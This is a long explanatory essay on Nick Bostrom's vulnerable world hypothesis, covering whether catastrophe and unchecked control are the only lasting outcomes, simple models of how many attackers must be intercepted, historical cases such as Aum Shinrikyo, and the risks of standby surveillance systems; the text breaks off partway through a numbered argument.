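# Catastrophe, Unchecked Control and Other Stable Outcomes in Vulnerable-World Models

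## The vulnerable world hypothesis and what counts as a stable outcome

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first becomes much better at policing individuals and governing states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2019 in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many readers conclude that if one technology could wreck civilization, then sooner or later either somebody will use it or some authority will grow powerful enough to stop everyone from using it, and nobody will be able to restrain that authority. Are catastrophe and unchecked control the only lasting outcomes?

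Writers outside philosophy also ask versions of this question. Daniel Schmachtenberger, in The Consilience Project's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* (2022), names chaotic breakdown and oppressive authoritarian control as two of the most likely "attractors" and looks for another. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, calls for a narrow path between catastrophe and dystopia in *The coming wave*. Whether such a path exists depends partly on facts about weapons and defenses and partly on what "lasting" and "control" mean. Writers on the subject use both words loosely.

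### Easy nukes

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

He shows what a black ball might look like by changing the history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed to read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that one could instead be made with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

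Szilard now has no good option. Few physicists will stop publishing if he asks them to without saying why, and explaining would spread the secret. A government could close every physics department, but the expelled students would try to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the method themselves. After a few cities had been destroyed, the authorities might confiscate glass and batteries and enforce the ban with paid informants, raids on homes and on-the-spot executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build another bomb. The knowledge survives, and people could use it again once they can make sheet glass.

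Bostrom's story already contains both halves of the supposed choice between catastrophe and unchecked control, but he chose the weapon's properties himself, so the story can't show how likely either one is. It does support the more modest claim that nobody in 1933 had grounds for assuming that bombs would be hard to make. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) puts the cost of electricity equal to the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion at roughly $50,000. That figure makes the escape look narrower, because it 
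suggests that the obstacle was the material rather than the energy.

### The hypothesis and its threshold

In Bostrom's exact wording the danger arises "unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is roughly the world as it stands, and it has three features:

1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept reliably enough to make illegal acts virtually impossible for an individual or small group, even acts that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
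2. Limited global governance. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, least of all when vital security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motives. A large population of people and states has the usual human spread of aims, much of it self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

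"Devastation" here means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen percent is more than double the share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by about 15 percent at most and mostly recovered within a few years.

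Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold for catastrophe below extinction. He wants to know how bad the harm must be to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or world government, and he thinks most people would put that point well short of extinction.

### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning, well-coordinated people go ahead with it | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment sets off a process that turns the Earth into strange matter |
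| 1 | Destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual brings it about | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | A few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power shoots first survives |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the damage adds up | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3 |

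The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 makes Type 0 seem less far-fetched. The bomb's designers calculated a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing.

For Type 1, the more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to use to devastate civilization. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead spend the year producing a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilization would fall within a few years.

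A Type 2a vulnerability can lead to catastrophe without fanatics. During the Cold War, missile submarines let each superpower retaliate after any attack, which removed much of the incentive to attack. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, fear of the other side's first strike might have been enough to start a war.

The worry about surveillance comes from Type 1. Threats of punishment do not deter people who will accept any consequence, so somebody has to notice their preparations and stop the attack. The worry about world government comes from Type 2a, where the dangerous actors are states. A state that sees everything its citizens do can still launch its missiles, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could just as easily make that problem worse. Type 2b requires agreement between states but little surveillance, because emissions build up slowly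 and governments can penalize polluters afterwards.

The types overlap if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions. One country that declines to police its own laboratories and basements would then endanger all the others, so a Type 1 problem would also be a problem of global governance. The fear of a worldwide police power is most justified in this case.

### Equilibrium, stability and no way back

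In Bostrom's usage, vulnerabilities open and close. The one in "easy nukes" opens when someone discovers an easy way to build a nuclear bomb. It closes when affordable protection arrives, or when industry has decayed so far that nobody can build the bomb. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. He calls the world "stabilized" against a vulnerability once it has left the semi-anarchic condition in a way that prevents the catastrophe. How long the new arrangement would last is a separate question, and people discussing it tend to confuse three ideas.

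In a game-theoretic equilibrium, nobody gains by changing course alone. When everyone drives on the right, for example, a driver who switches to the left only causes a crash. But such an equilibrium can be fragile. Depositors leave their money in a bank because the others do, and none gains by withdrawing alone, but a rumor that leads enough of them to withdraw at once will start a run.

A system in a dynamically stable state returns to that state after a small disturbance. If someone opens a window in a room with a thermostat, the temperature drops, the heating comes on, and the room warms up again. A pencil balanced on its point is at rest but not stable, because a breath would knock it over.

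Political models can have resting points both at the extremes and in between. *Near critical interior dynamics in a model of state society interaction* (2026) models the strength of the state and the strength of society as two interacting quantities. The equations have resting points where the state dominates completely, where society does, and where both have vanished. There can also be an interior resting point where the two coexist, and the system returns to it after a small push, though it may wander for a long time first. A balanced stable outcome is therefore at least mathematically coherent, but whether real societies behave like these equations is an open question. The resting points at the extremes also don't show that anything drifts toward them, since a resting point need not attract nearby states.

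An absorbing state is one that can never be left. Human extinction is the clearest large-scale example. Most political conditions can only approach this permanence, so philosophers have defined a looser notion. Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) calls a set of conditions a "persistent state" if a world that enters it can be expected to remain there for an extremely long time. An earlier version of the paper used "attractor states" in the corresponding headings, but that term implies that the world tends to move toward the state, whereas a persistent state need only be hard to leave.

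The Cold War suggests that an equilibrium can still be dangerous. Once both superpowers could retaliate after any attack, neither stood to gain by striking first, so mutual deterrence was close to an equilibrium. But there were also false alarms and accidents, and scholars disagree about how dangerous the period was. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on a dataset of near misses, that puts the chance of avoiding nuclear war below 50 percent. Others, including Kenneth Waltz, think the danger was very low throughout. If the pessimists are anywhere near right, deterrence carried a serious hazard, meaning the yearly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it has not struck yet. Even a hazard of 1 percent a year leaves only about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century.

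Neither of the two supposedly final outcomes is absorbing by definition. Devastation at Bostrom's threshold is an event that 85 percent of humanity may survive. In the dark version of "easy nukes", the survivors could rebuild, rediscover the bomb and collapse again in a repeating cycle. Devastation is absorbing only if it ends in extinction or a collapse from which nobody recovers. Unchecked control becomes absorbing under lock-in, when nobody inside or outside the regime can change it.

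A sensible requirement for a third outcome is that it recovers from ordinary shocks and has a low hazard of falling into something irreversible. Requiring it to be absorbing, or impossible to leave, would be strange, because a society that can still correct its mistakes can also still go wrong. Even if only catastrophe and tyranny are permanent, a freer arrangement could last a very long time.

### Strong control and unchecked control

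Control is strong when the authority can detect a forbidden act, stop it, and make people comply. It is unchecked when no election, court, rival or revolt can limit or remove whoever holds it. Existing states show that one can occur without the other. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) places Britain and the United States among countries where a strong state faces a strong society, and shows Iran after 1979 and China after 1949 moving into dominance by the state. The Democratic Republic of the Congo ends up low in both state and societal power, so a weak state does not guarantee a strong society. These placements are adequate as illustrations, but they follow the categories of a well-known book by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, and language models may partly be repeating what they have read about it.

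Britain and the United States are strong states with checks on their power, but neither can make it virtually impossible for a small group to commit a crime, which is the standard Bostrom has in mind. It is much less clear whether a state could keep such checks while intercepting nearly every attempt.

People most often conflate preventing catastrophe with unchecked control when they discuss surveillance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists AI-assisted surveillance and lie detection among the ways a set of values could become locked in, but also notes that the same tools could help catch bioterrorists and people plotting a coup. Exposing coup plotters protects the checks on power. Whether a surveillance system protects those checks or helps lock in a set of values depends on who runs it and who can refuse to let it run.

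Bostrom asks for strong but fairly narrow control. He wants states able to suppress acts that an overwhelming majority condemns, and some institution able to resolve the gravest conflicts between states. Neither has to reach into the rest of life. But he grants that, as far as the hypothesis goes, a single superpower dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency would also serve, so his argument does not require checks on that control.

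*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which terrorists have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and narrow culture, making the future 5 percent less valuable at every later time. If an untroubled future is worth 1, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it has an expected value of 0.95, so refusing is better. But the whole loss comes from the lock-in and the narrowing of culture, which the example assumes. Accepting a government that stopped bioweapons equally well and could still be removed would be better than refusing it, so the dispute is over whether anyone can build one.

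### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He offers a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. This reason carries more weight the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He does not reach a verdict on surveillance or world government. He says almost nothing about their dangers because, in his view, people already know them well, and he warns readers not to mistake his silence for dismissal.

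Readers regularly come away with a cruder version of Bostrom's argument. The Next Web (2019) joked that all we need is a ubiquitous surveillance state and a one-world government, though it did mention that Bostrom was not endorsing the hypothesis. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributed to him the claim that even a small credence in the hypothesis requires watching everyone on earth. Commenters objected that he claims no such thing. The essay's author conceded some sloppy language but pointed to the summary at the start of Bostrom's paper, which says that a general capacity to handle weapons that anyone can make "would need" real-time worldwide surveillance. That is a strong statement, but it describes what a general capacity would require and does not advise anyone to acquire one.

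The essay's author also argued that good vaccines or protective equipment could prevent catastrophe without surveillance. One commenter replied that a weapon vaccines can stop is not a black ball, because a black ball devastates civilization by default. The commenter is right under the definitions, and the reply makes the disagreement more useful, because whether black balls exist now depends on how good defenses can get.

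Nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis by experiment in the usual way. Nielsen notes that it concerns all possible future technologies, and that the danger of each depends on its surroundings. For example, whether a molecule starts a pandemic depends on the immune systems it encounters. He proposes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such ruinous capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and he treats the positions between the two as a continuum.

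There may also be remedies besides policing and global governance. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping the space of possible technologies so that people can locate the black balls before drawing them. He also proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual by working against totalitarianism, which he suspects of radicalizing many of its members. His main example is a character in a Chinese science fiction novel, so the size of the effect is unknown. If the effect is real, heavier surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to stop.

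## How many attackers would have to be stopped

When individuals or small groups can do the damage, which is Bostrom's Type 1, the size of the danger comes down to a multiplication of four quantities:

- N, the number of people able to use the weapon
- w, the share of them who would try in a given year
- s, the chance that an attempt succeeds if nobody interferes
- q, the interception rate, or the share of attempts that somebody stops in time

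The expected number of successful attacks per year is N × w × s × (1 − q). If a single success would devastate civilization, this number is also the hazard. The chance that no attack succeeds in T years is e to the power of −(hazard × T), where e is about 2.718. The formula is exponential because the world has to survive each short stretch of time in turn, and the chances of surviving each stretch multiply.

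### Two illustrations

The inputs in both cases are invented. Suppose first that any of the world's 8 billion people can build a weapon that destroys one city, as in "easy nukes", that one in a million tries each year, and that every unhindered attempt succeeds. That makes 8,000 attempts a year, or 80,000 a decade. To lose only one city a decade, the authorities would have to stop all but one of those 80,000 attempts, an interception rate of about 99.999 percent. Bostrom points out that even well-run states fail to prevent every murder, and the false alarms at such a standard would cause problems of their own.

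Now suppose that only 10,000 specialists can use the weapon, but one success is enough to devastate civilization. If they are just as willing, the hazard is 0.01 a year. Without interception, the chance of at least one success within a century is about 63 percent. If the police stop nine attempts in ten, that chance falls to about 10 percent.

| People able to attack | Interception rate | Successes per year | Chance of at least one in a century |
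|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 99.999% | 0.08 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | none | 0.01 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.001 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 1,000 | none | 0.001 | 10% |

An interception rate that would limit the losses to about one city a decade would be nearly useless if each of those 8 billion people could destroy everything. But ordinary police work might greatly reduce the danger from a weapon that few people can use.

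The table also shows that restricting access can prevent as many attacks as interception can. Cutting the number of people able to attack from 10,000 to 1,000 has exactly the same effect as stopping nine attempts in ten. In the city case, if only 100,000 people could build the bomb, the world would lose about one city a decade even with no interception. Restricting access also burdens far fewer people than watching everyone would.

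Bostrom suggests some limits of this kind for biology. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so their customers wouldn't need to own synthesis machines. Laboratories could screen job applicants more closely during the first years of a dangerous technique, while it still takes special skill. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens already have to vet staff with access to them. Bostrom points out that a bad actor can look for a country with laxer rules, and that the rules mostly cover materials, while information and technology are increasingly the concern. Restricting access doesn't work at all if the ingredients are as common as glass and batteries.

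Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, but that is a share of the people alive at one time, not a yearly rate. In a population of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each tries only once, the world faces 8,000 attempts, followed only by those of new recruits. With about 130 million births a year, one in a million would add roughly 130 attackers annually. Holding losses to one city a decade would then require intercepting about 99.9 percent of them. That is less absurd than 99.999 percent, but the first wave would still destroy 80 cities even if the police stopped 99 percent of it.

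### Punishment and persuasion

Governments prevent crime mostly by threatening to punish it, which lowers w. Bostrom's list of possible motives for destroying a city includes extortion and curiosity, and a high chance of prison would presumably deter many people with those motives. It would do little to deter people driven by ideological hatred, delusion or a wish to die. Deterrence can therefore lower w only so far, and the people it fails to deter are the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom argues that for a sufficiently destructive weapon, deterrence would be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught, because the arrest would come after the attack.

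A society could instead try to shrink the residual, for example by improving mental health care or reducing extremism. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. He states the assumption behind this figure but omits the calculation, which is short.

If n people would use the weapon and it takes K users to devastate civilization, devastation follows when K is no larger than n. Nobody knows in advance how destructive the next weapon will be, so Bostrom treats each order of magnitude of K as about equally likely. K is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. Halving n saves civilization only if K lies between n/2 and n. On a logarithmic scale that gap has a width of log 2, so the share of the risk that halving n removes is log 2 divided by the width of K's whole possible range. If K could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000, that share is 0.30 /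 3, or 10 percent. If the range runs from 1 to a million, it is 0.30 / 6, or 5 percent.

In the hazard formula, halving w halves the hazard. In the example with 10,000 specialists, that would cut the risk over a century from 63 to 39 percent, because the example fixes the weapon's properties at a point where a factor of two matters. The result differs because it covers the whole range of possible weapons. Most of these are either so destructive that half the attackers would be more than enough to cause a catastrophe or so limited that all of them would not be enough.

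The same derivation applies to measures that don't change motives, though. Stopping half of all attempts, or halving the number of people with access, would also remove only 5 to 10 percent of the risk. Combining measures to cut successful attacks by a factor of 100 would remove between a third and two thirds. So the argument counts against relying on any single modest measure but gives no reason to prefer surveillance. It also leaves out timing. Halving a hazard of 1 percent a year doubles the average wait from 100 to 200 years, which could be decisive if a vaccine or some other protection arrives in the meantime.

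### Putting real numbers in

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses nearly the same structure to estimate how many people could deliberately start an epidemic, alone or in a very small group. The estimate starts from about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others, all with enough money for the equipment. Most of them would fail in the laboratory, and screening, police or practical mishaps would stop many of the rest. That leaves about 89,000 people worldwide.

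Righetti estimates that about 0.3 per million of the biologists, 0.03 per million of the other graduates and 0.01 per million of everyone else would attempt an attack each year, which works out at roughly one competent attempt a century. About a fifth of such attempts would start an epidemic, so the yearly risk is around 0.15 percent, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. If AI systems gave amateurs substantial help with the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody took countermeasures, the risk would rise to about 1 percent a year. Six subject experts and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed the estimate, and their median figures were slightly lower, at 0.1 and 0.6 percent.

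The annual risk of one percent is the same as in the invented case of the 10,000 specialists, but it is the risk of a much smaller event. Righetti counts any attack that kills at least 10,000 people and uses 2.5 million deaths as the central figure. Bostrom's threshold would be about 1.2 billion deaths.

The weakest input is w. Righetti compares the intention with rare acts that are better recorded. Known plots by Americans to assassinate their president, for example, come to about 0.1 per million people per year. Experts and forecasters surveyed on the question gave figures for science graduates ranging from below 0.01 to 100 per million. If w were 0.03 per million in the "easy nukes" case, there would be 240 attempts a year instead of 8,000, and an interception rate of 99.96 percent would hold losses to one city a decade. That is still extremely demanding, but the answer depends heavily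 on a guess about motives.

Past attacks cannot show how many attackers would have to be stopped, because many plots never become attacks. *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism* calls this "plot attrition" and finds, using data on jihadism in Europe, that common research designs can give different results depending on whether they include foiled plots. Public sources list only about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, yet some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year there intend to use it. Few recorded attacks could mean that hardly anyone tries or that many try and the police stop them, and the outcome would be very different in each case if a much easier weapon appeared.

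The inputs also affect one another. People are less likely to begin a project if they expect it to take a year with a 1 percent chance of success than if they expect it to take three months with a 20 percent chance. A technology that makes a weapon easier to build can therefore raise N, w and s together, so changing only one of them in the formula will underestimate the effect.

### Teams, persistence and Aum Shinrikyo

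Many destructive projects need more than one person, which lowers the risk considerably. START (2017), a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, found that two thirds of jihadist attacks and plots against the American homeland involved one person and another 16.7 percent involved two. If those plots are typical, five sixths of plots would have too few people to build a weapon that needs at least three. They may not be typical, since someone planning a shooting doesn't need to recruit specialists such as chemists.

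Groups are also easier to catch. In figures Righetti collects, an average of 1,900 days passed between lone attackers' first preparations and their arrest, compared with 370 for groups. People also drop out of long projects. Righetti estimates that only about 8 percent of those who would spend a month building a biological weapon would keep going for a year. Bostrom's hypothetical pathogen takes five people a year of work, so far fewer people would probably try to make it than one that a single person could make in a month. Bostrom may still be right that somebody would use it within a few years, but he doesn't estimate how many teams would form to make it.

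The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented group that did form. It tried biological weapons before releasing the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) examined its chemical and biological weapons programs, drawing on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. The head of its biological program had done doctoral studies in virology. The cult nevertheless appears to have harmed no one with a biological weapon, despite repeated attempts over several years. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

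In the formula, s and q were both close to zero. The authorities did not notice the early attacks. When neighbors complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, the police collected samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. Bleek finds "both comfort and concern" in the case. The work was harder than popular accounts suggest, but the cult was also careless, and a more competent group might do better. Aum kept trying after each failure, so its attempts were hardly independent, and an early failed attack gave the police a chance to prevent later ones.

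Al-Qaeda also sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks both groups would probably have used them. But a group that wants to kill a great many people may not want to kill everyone. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda directed its scientists toward weapons that do not spread from person to person, perhaps because a contagious disease would also kill its own supporters. The residual may therefore be much larger for a weapon that destroys one city than for one that kills everyone. The illustrations use a single w for both, which probably overstates the danger from the second.

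After the subway attack, several prominent Americans predicted mass-casualty terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looks back at these predictions from about 25 years after Aum was active. The predicted catastrophe did not happen in that time, which suggests that informed people overestimated w, s or both for the weapons of the time.

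### When attacks come in waves

The exponential formula assumes that attempts are independent and arrive at a steady rate, but terrorism tends to come in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. Bostrom expects the first nuclear attack by an individual to make the idea familiar everywhere, and studies of mass shootings and suicides suggest that publicity can produce imitators. But COVID-19 does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or the Islamic State.

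Imitation matters most for weapons that destroy one city at a time. Suppose each successful attack inspires five further attempts. If the police stop 90 percent of them, each success leads to an average of 0.5 more, and the chain dies out after doubling the damage. If they stop only half, each success leads to an average of 2.5 more, and the attacks multiply until the supply of willing people runs out. The attacks stop multiplying in this example once the police intercept 80 percent of attempts, so a moderate improvement in policing could greatly reduce the number of attacks. For a weapon that needs only one success, it doesn't matter whether a success inspires imitators, though publicity for a failed attempt could still be dangerous.

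Many interceptions can also fail at once. If the police in the "easy nukes" world stopped 99.999 percent of attackers in nine years out of ten, but only 90 percent in the tenth because of a war or a coup, 800 cities would be destroyed that year. The average interception rate is a poor measure of safety if attackers can wait for a bad year, or if one of them finds a flaw in the system and tells the others.

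### Sotos and the silent galaxy

Some writers have used the same arithmetic to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) argues that every species able to build rockets soon learns to engineer its own biology, and that some individual then designs a pathogen that kills everyone. John Sotos turned the idea into a model with two parameters in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). The first describes how widely biotechnology spreads the power to end civilization, and roughly corresponds to N. The second describes psychology and society, and covers the yearly chance that a given person with that power ends civilization. A civilization's expected lifetime is less than 1 divided by the product of the two.

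Sotos sets the first parameter with data from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and gets a median survival time for humanity of decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about psychology. He also calculates that only one civilization in 10^24 would be left after 80 times the median survival time, because the number of survivors halves in each period and 2^80 is about 10^24.

The halving requires the hazard to stay the same forever, which is the least plausible part of the model. A civilization that developed good defenses, or merely restricted access, would lower the hazard. Uncertainty about the hazard also raises the chance of survival for a given average. If the hazard is equally likely to be 2 percent a year or zero, the average is 1 percent, but the chance of surviving a century is 57 percent, compared with 37 percent if the hazard is known to be 1 percent. The chance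 of surviving indefinitely is still one half. The estimate in decades also depends on how many biologists could end civilization. In Righetti's much more detailed count, most trained biologists could not even complete the laboratory work for an ordinary epidemic.

### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson is skeptical that small groups can do more and more damage. In his 2018 blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, hacking or anything else. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, compared weapons by their theoretical lethality per dollar and found nuclear weapons about level with the AK-47 rifle. Heavier weapons also need large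 support teams, and he found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

A commenter replied that thieves do not pay what a bomb cost to develop, which is a fair objection to measuring lethality per dollar. Hanson's challenge is still a problem for anyone who claims that the danger has been rising steadily, but less so for Bostrom, whose "easy nukes" would arrive as a single discovery without a gradual rise in danger beforehand. Data over time also now exist for one of the inputs. Righetti reproduces data showing AI systems' scores on eight biology tests climbing quickly relative to human experts. These scores are only distantly related to deaths, but they bear on how many people could acquire the necessary skills.

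Hanson also worries that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy, because people can imagine equally extreme scenarios of too much government, and nobody knows how to weigh the two kinds against each other. That is a good reason not to treat the figure of 8,000 attempts a year as a forecast.

Nielsen asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", instructions for causing immense destruction that are simple, cheap and very hard for governments to control. His Friendly World Hypothesis, the rough opposite of Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, concerns whether civilization is "extinguished". Bostrom's hypothesis sets a far lower threshold for destruction, so the two could both be true if, for example, people kept destroying cities but civilization always survived.

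Nielsen argues that dangerous inventions usually come from people who understand how something works and search on purpose, and that such people can find things that billions of years of chance would miss. This is a reply to one argument for a friendly world, that if ruin were easy, somebody would have stumbled on it by now. Even experts can be badly wrong about what is possible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

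To show what an unsuspected vulnerability might look like, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and once their chemists learn to make a little oxygen and a hot spark, anyone could set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. If the chemistry holds, the planet's records would show no trend in the damage one person could do until the day of the fire. We can't infer from this example how likely it is that Earth has a similar hidden vulnerability.

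## The argument that only two outcomes remain

If billions of people could each devastate civilization, intercepting 99.999 percent of attempts would be nearly useless. Many readers therefore think that such a world could survive only under an all-seeing authority. Bostrom partly agrees, because he finds each of the other ways of making a vulnerable world safe too weak, which leaves much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. The further claim that nobody could check such an authority comes mostly from other writers.

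### Ruling out the other remedies

Bostrom treats each condition in the vulnerable world hypothesis as a possible way out. People could stop developing technology, change what people want, police individuals far better, or govern states far better.

Stopping technology altogether is the easiest option to dismiss. Bostrom uses "technology" to cover scientific ideas and institutional designs as well as machines, so a halt would end nearly all inventive activity. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Giving up particular lines of research makes more sense to him. One candidate is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make weapons material easier to produce, a risk that slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly justify. Slowing dangerous inventions relative to protective ones can buy time, but it is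 not a lasting solution if destruction remains easier than protection even when technology is mature.

Whether changing motives could prevent catastrophe depends on the type of vulnerability. If a single attacker anywhere could cause it, the apocalyptic residual would have to shrink to zero. If the danger comes from a few governments, a modest change could help a great deal. For example, if two nuclear powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do, they would have little reason to fear a first strike.

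To illustrate damage that adds up from many small acts, Bostrom imagines a private action that saves each person a fraction X of their income and devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent would tempt that many people. Suppose the threshold is 1 percent and a great moral improvement raises it to 2 percent. The improvement protects civilization from this action only if the saving is between 1 and 2 percent, because a smaller saving would not have tempted half the world anyway and a larger one still would.

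Narrower countermeasures have gaps too. Restricting materials fails when they are widely available, and people who will accept any punishment can't be deterred. Secrecy can't stop someone else from making the same discovery, and trying to keep results secret can backfire. Bostrom suspects that a public argument over whether to publish certain bird flu results drew more attention to them than quiet publication would have. A laboratory's precautions don't make other laboratories careful, and a risk assessment reduces risk only if somebody acts on it.

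That leaves policing and global governance, which Bostrom thinks would together stabilize the world against most vulnerabilities. But he demands a *general* ability to handle black balls, so he sets aside any remedy that works against only some of them. Vaccines and laboratory rules fail this requirement, even if they would stop every black ball humanity ever draws. In practice, he suggests beginning with partial measures, such as tracking biotechnology equipment and protecting whistleblowers, but warns that their protection might be temporary.

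Policing and governance don't quite pass the test either. In a Type 0 case, such as a physics experiment with a hidden danger, a world government that shared the scientists' mistake would approve the experiment. Bostrom notes that leaders with great powers of surveillance might become more or less prone to such mistakes. Eliminating the other remedies therefore shows that none of them alone covers nearly everything, but not that a combination of narrower remedies would fail against the weapons people actually invent.

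### Why not wait for a warning?

Bostrom doubts that the world would react in time if it waited for a particular danger to appear. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew for decades that they might destroy each other. Scrapping most of their nuclear weapons would have reduced the danger and saved much of the more than $10 trillion that he estimates humanity spent on them, but they managed only limited disarmament. Even when the stakes are obvious, governments need time to negotiate, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. Bostrom does mention a success, the Montreal Protocol, which dealt with ozone-destroying chemicals.

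A weapon that individuals could use might leave far less time. Bostrom imagines that a respected laboratory publishes a result in *Science* and a blogger then works out how anybody could use it for mass destruction. In a bad case, he writes, the lead time "could be as short as hours or days". It could even be negative, if officials could not explain the danger to the public without telling potential attackers how to cause it. His most extreme example of surveillance, the "High-tech Panopticon", would take many years to build, because it requires everyone to wear cameras and microphones while software interprets the recordings in real time.

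The authorities would have only "hours or days" in the worst case, when people can build the weapon almost at once from materials they already have. If the weapon were the hypothetical pathogen that takes five people working for a year to make, the authorities would have about a year. That is too short to build the Panopticon, but it might be enough to restrict a key ingredient or put a few hundred laboratories under guard. The timing argument is therefore much weaker for weapons that take time and skill to make than for the easiest ones.

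For weapons that are easiest to make, Bostrom considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it unused. This would allow a quick response without subjecting everyone to constant police attention in normal times.

The obvious objection is that somebody could seize the system or start using it. Bostrom quotes Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that officials may activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government acting out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence could use them against the population. Bostrom accepts that this is a real drawback and calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism".

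The risk of seizure also lasts as long as the system does. At a hypothetical 0.5 percent a year, the chance of at least one seizure within a century would be about 39 percent, even if no black ball ever appeared. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, uses the term "response risk" for the danger that such research recommends measures that do more harm than good, and points to many historical precedents. A standby system might also attract the people it is supposed to stop, since anyone who wanted to do enormous harm would have a reason to apply for a job running it.

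Bostrom has two main replies. One is to design the system so that it operates only with the consent of several independent parties and shows each official only the information they need, which he calls structured transparency. The other is that a careful project begun in calm times could prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. He expects that in the "easy nukes" world, once a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A government acting under those conditions would spend little time on safeguards.

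But a frightened government that inherits a finished surveillance system can remove its safeguards instead of building a new system. Building early therefore makes tyranny less likely only if the safeguards are harder to remove than a new system would be to build. Bostrom leaves open how likely such a design is to work in practice. He also warns that even a system that worked perfectly might inspire copies elsewhere that lack its democratic protections.

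With the timing argument added, the whole case for a forced choice runs as follows:

1. Technology will eventually give a great many people the means to devastate civilization.
2. Only near-perfect interception, everywhere, can stop all of them.
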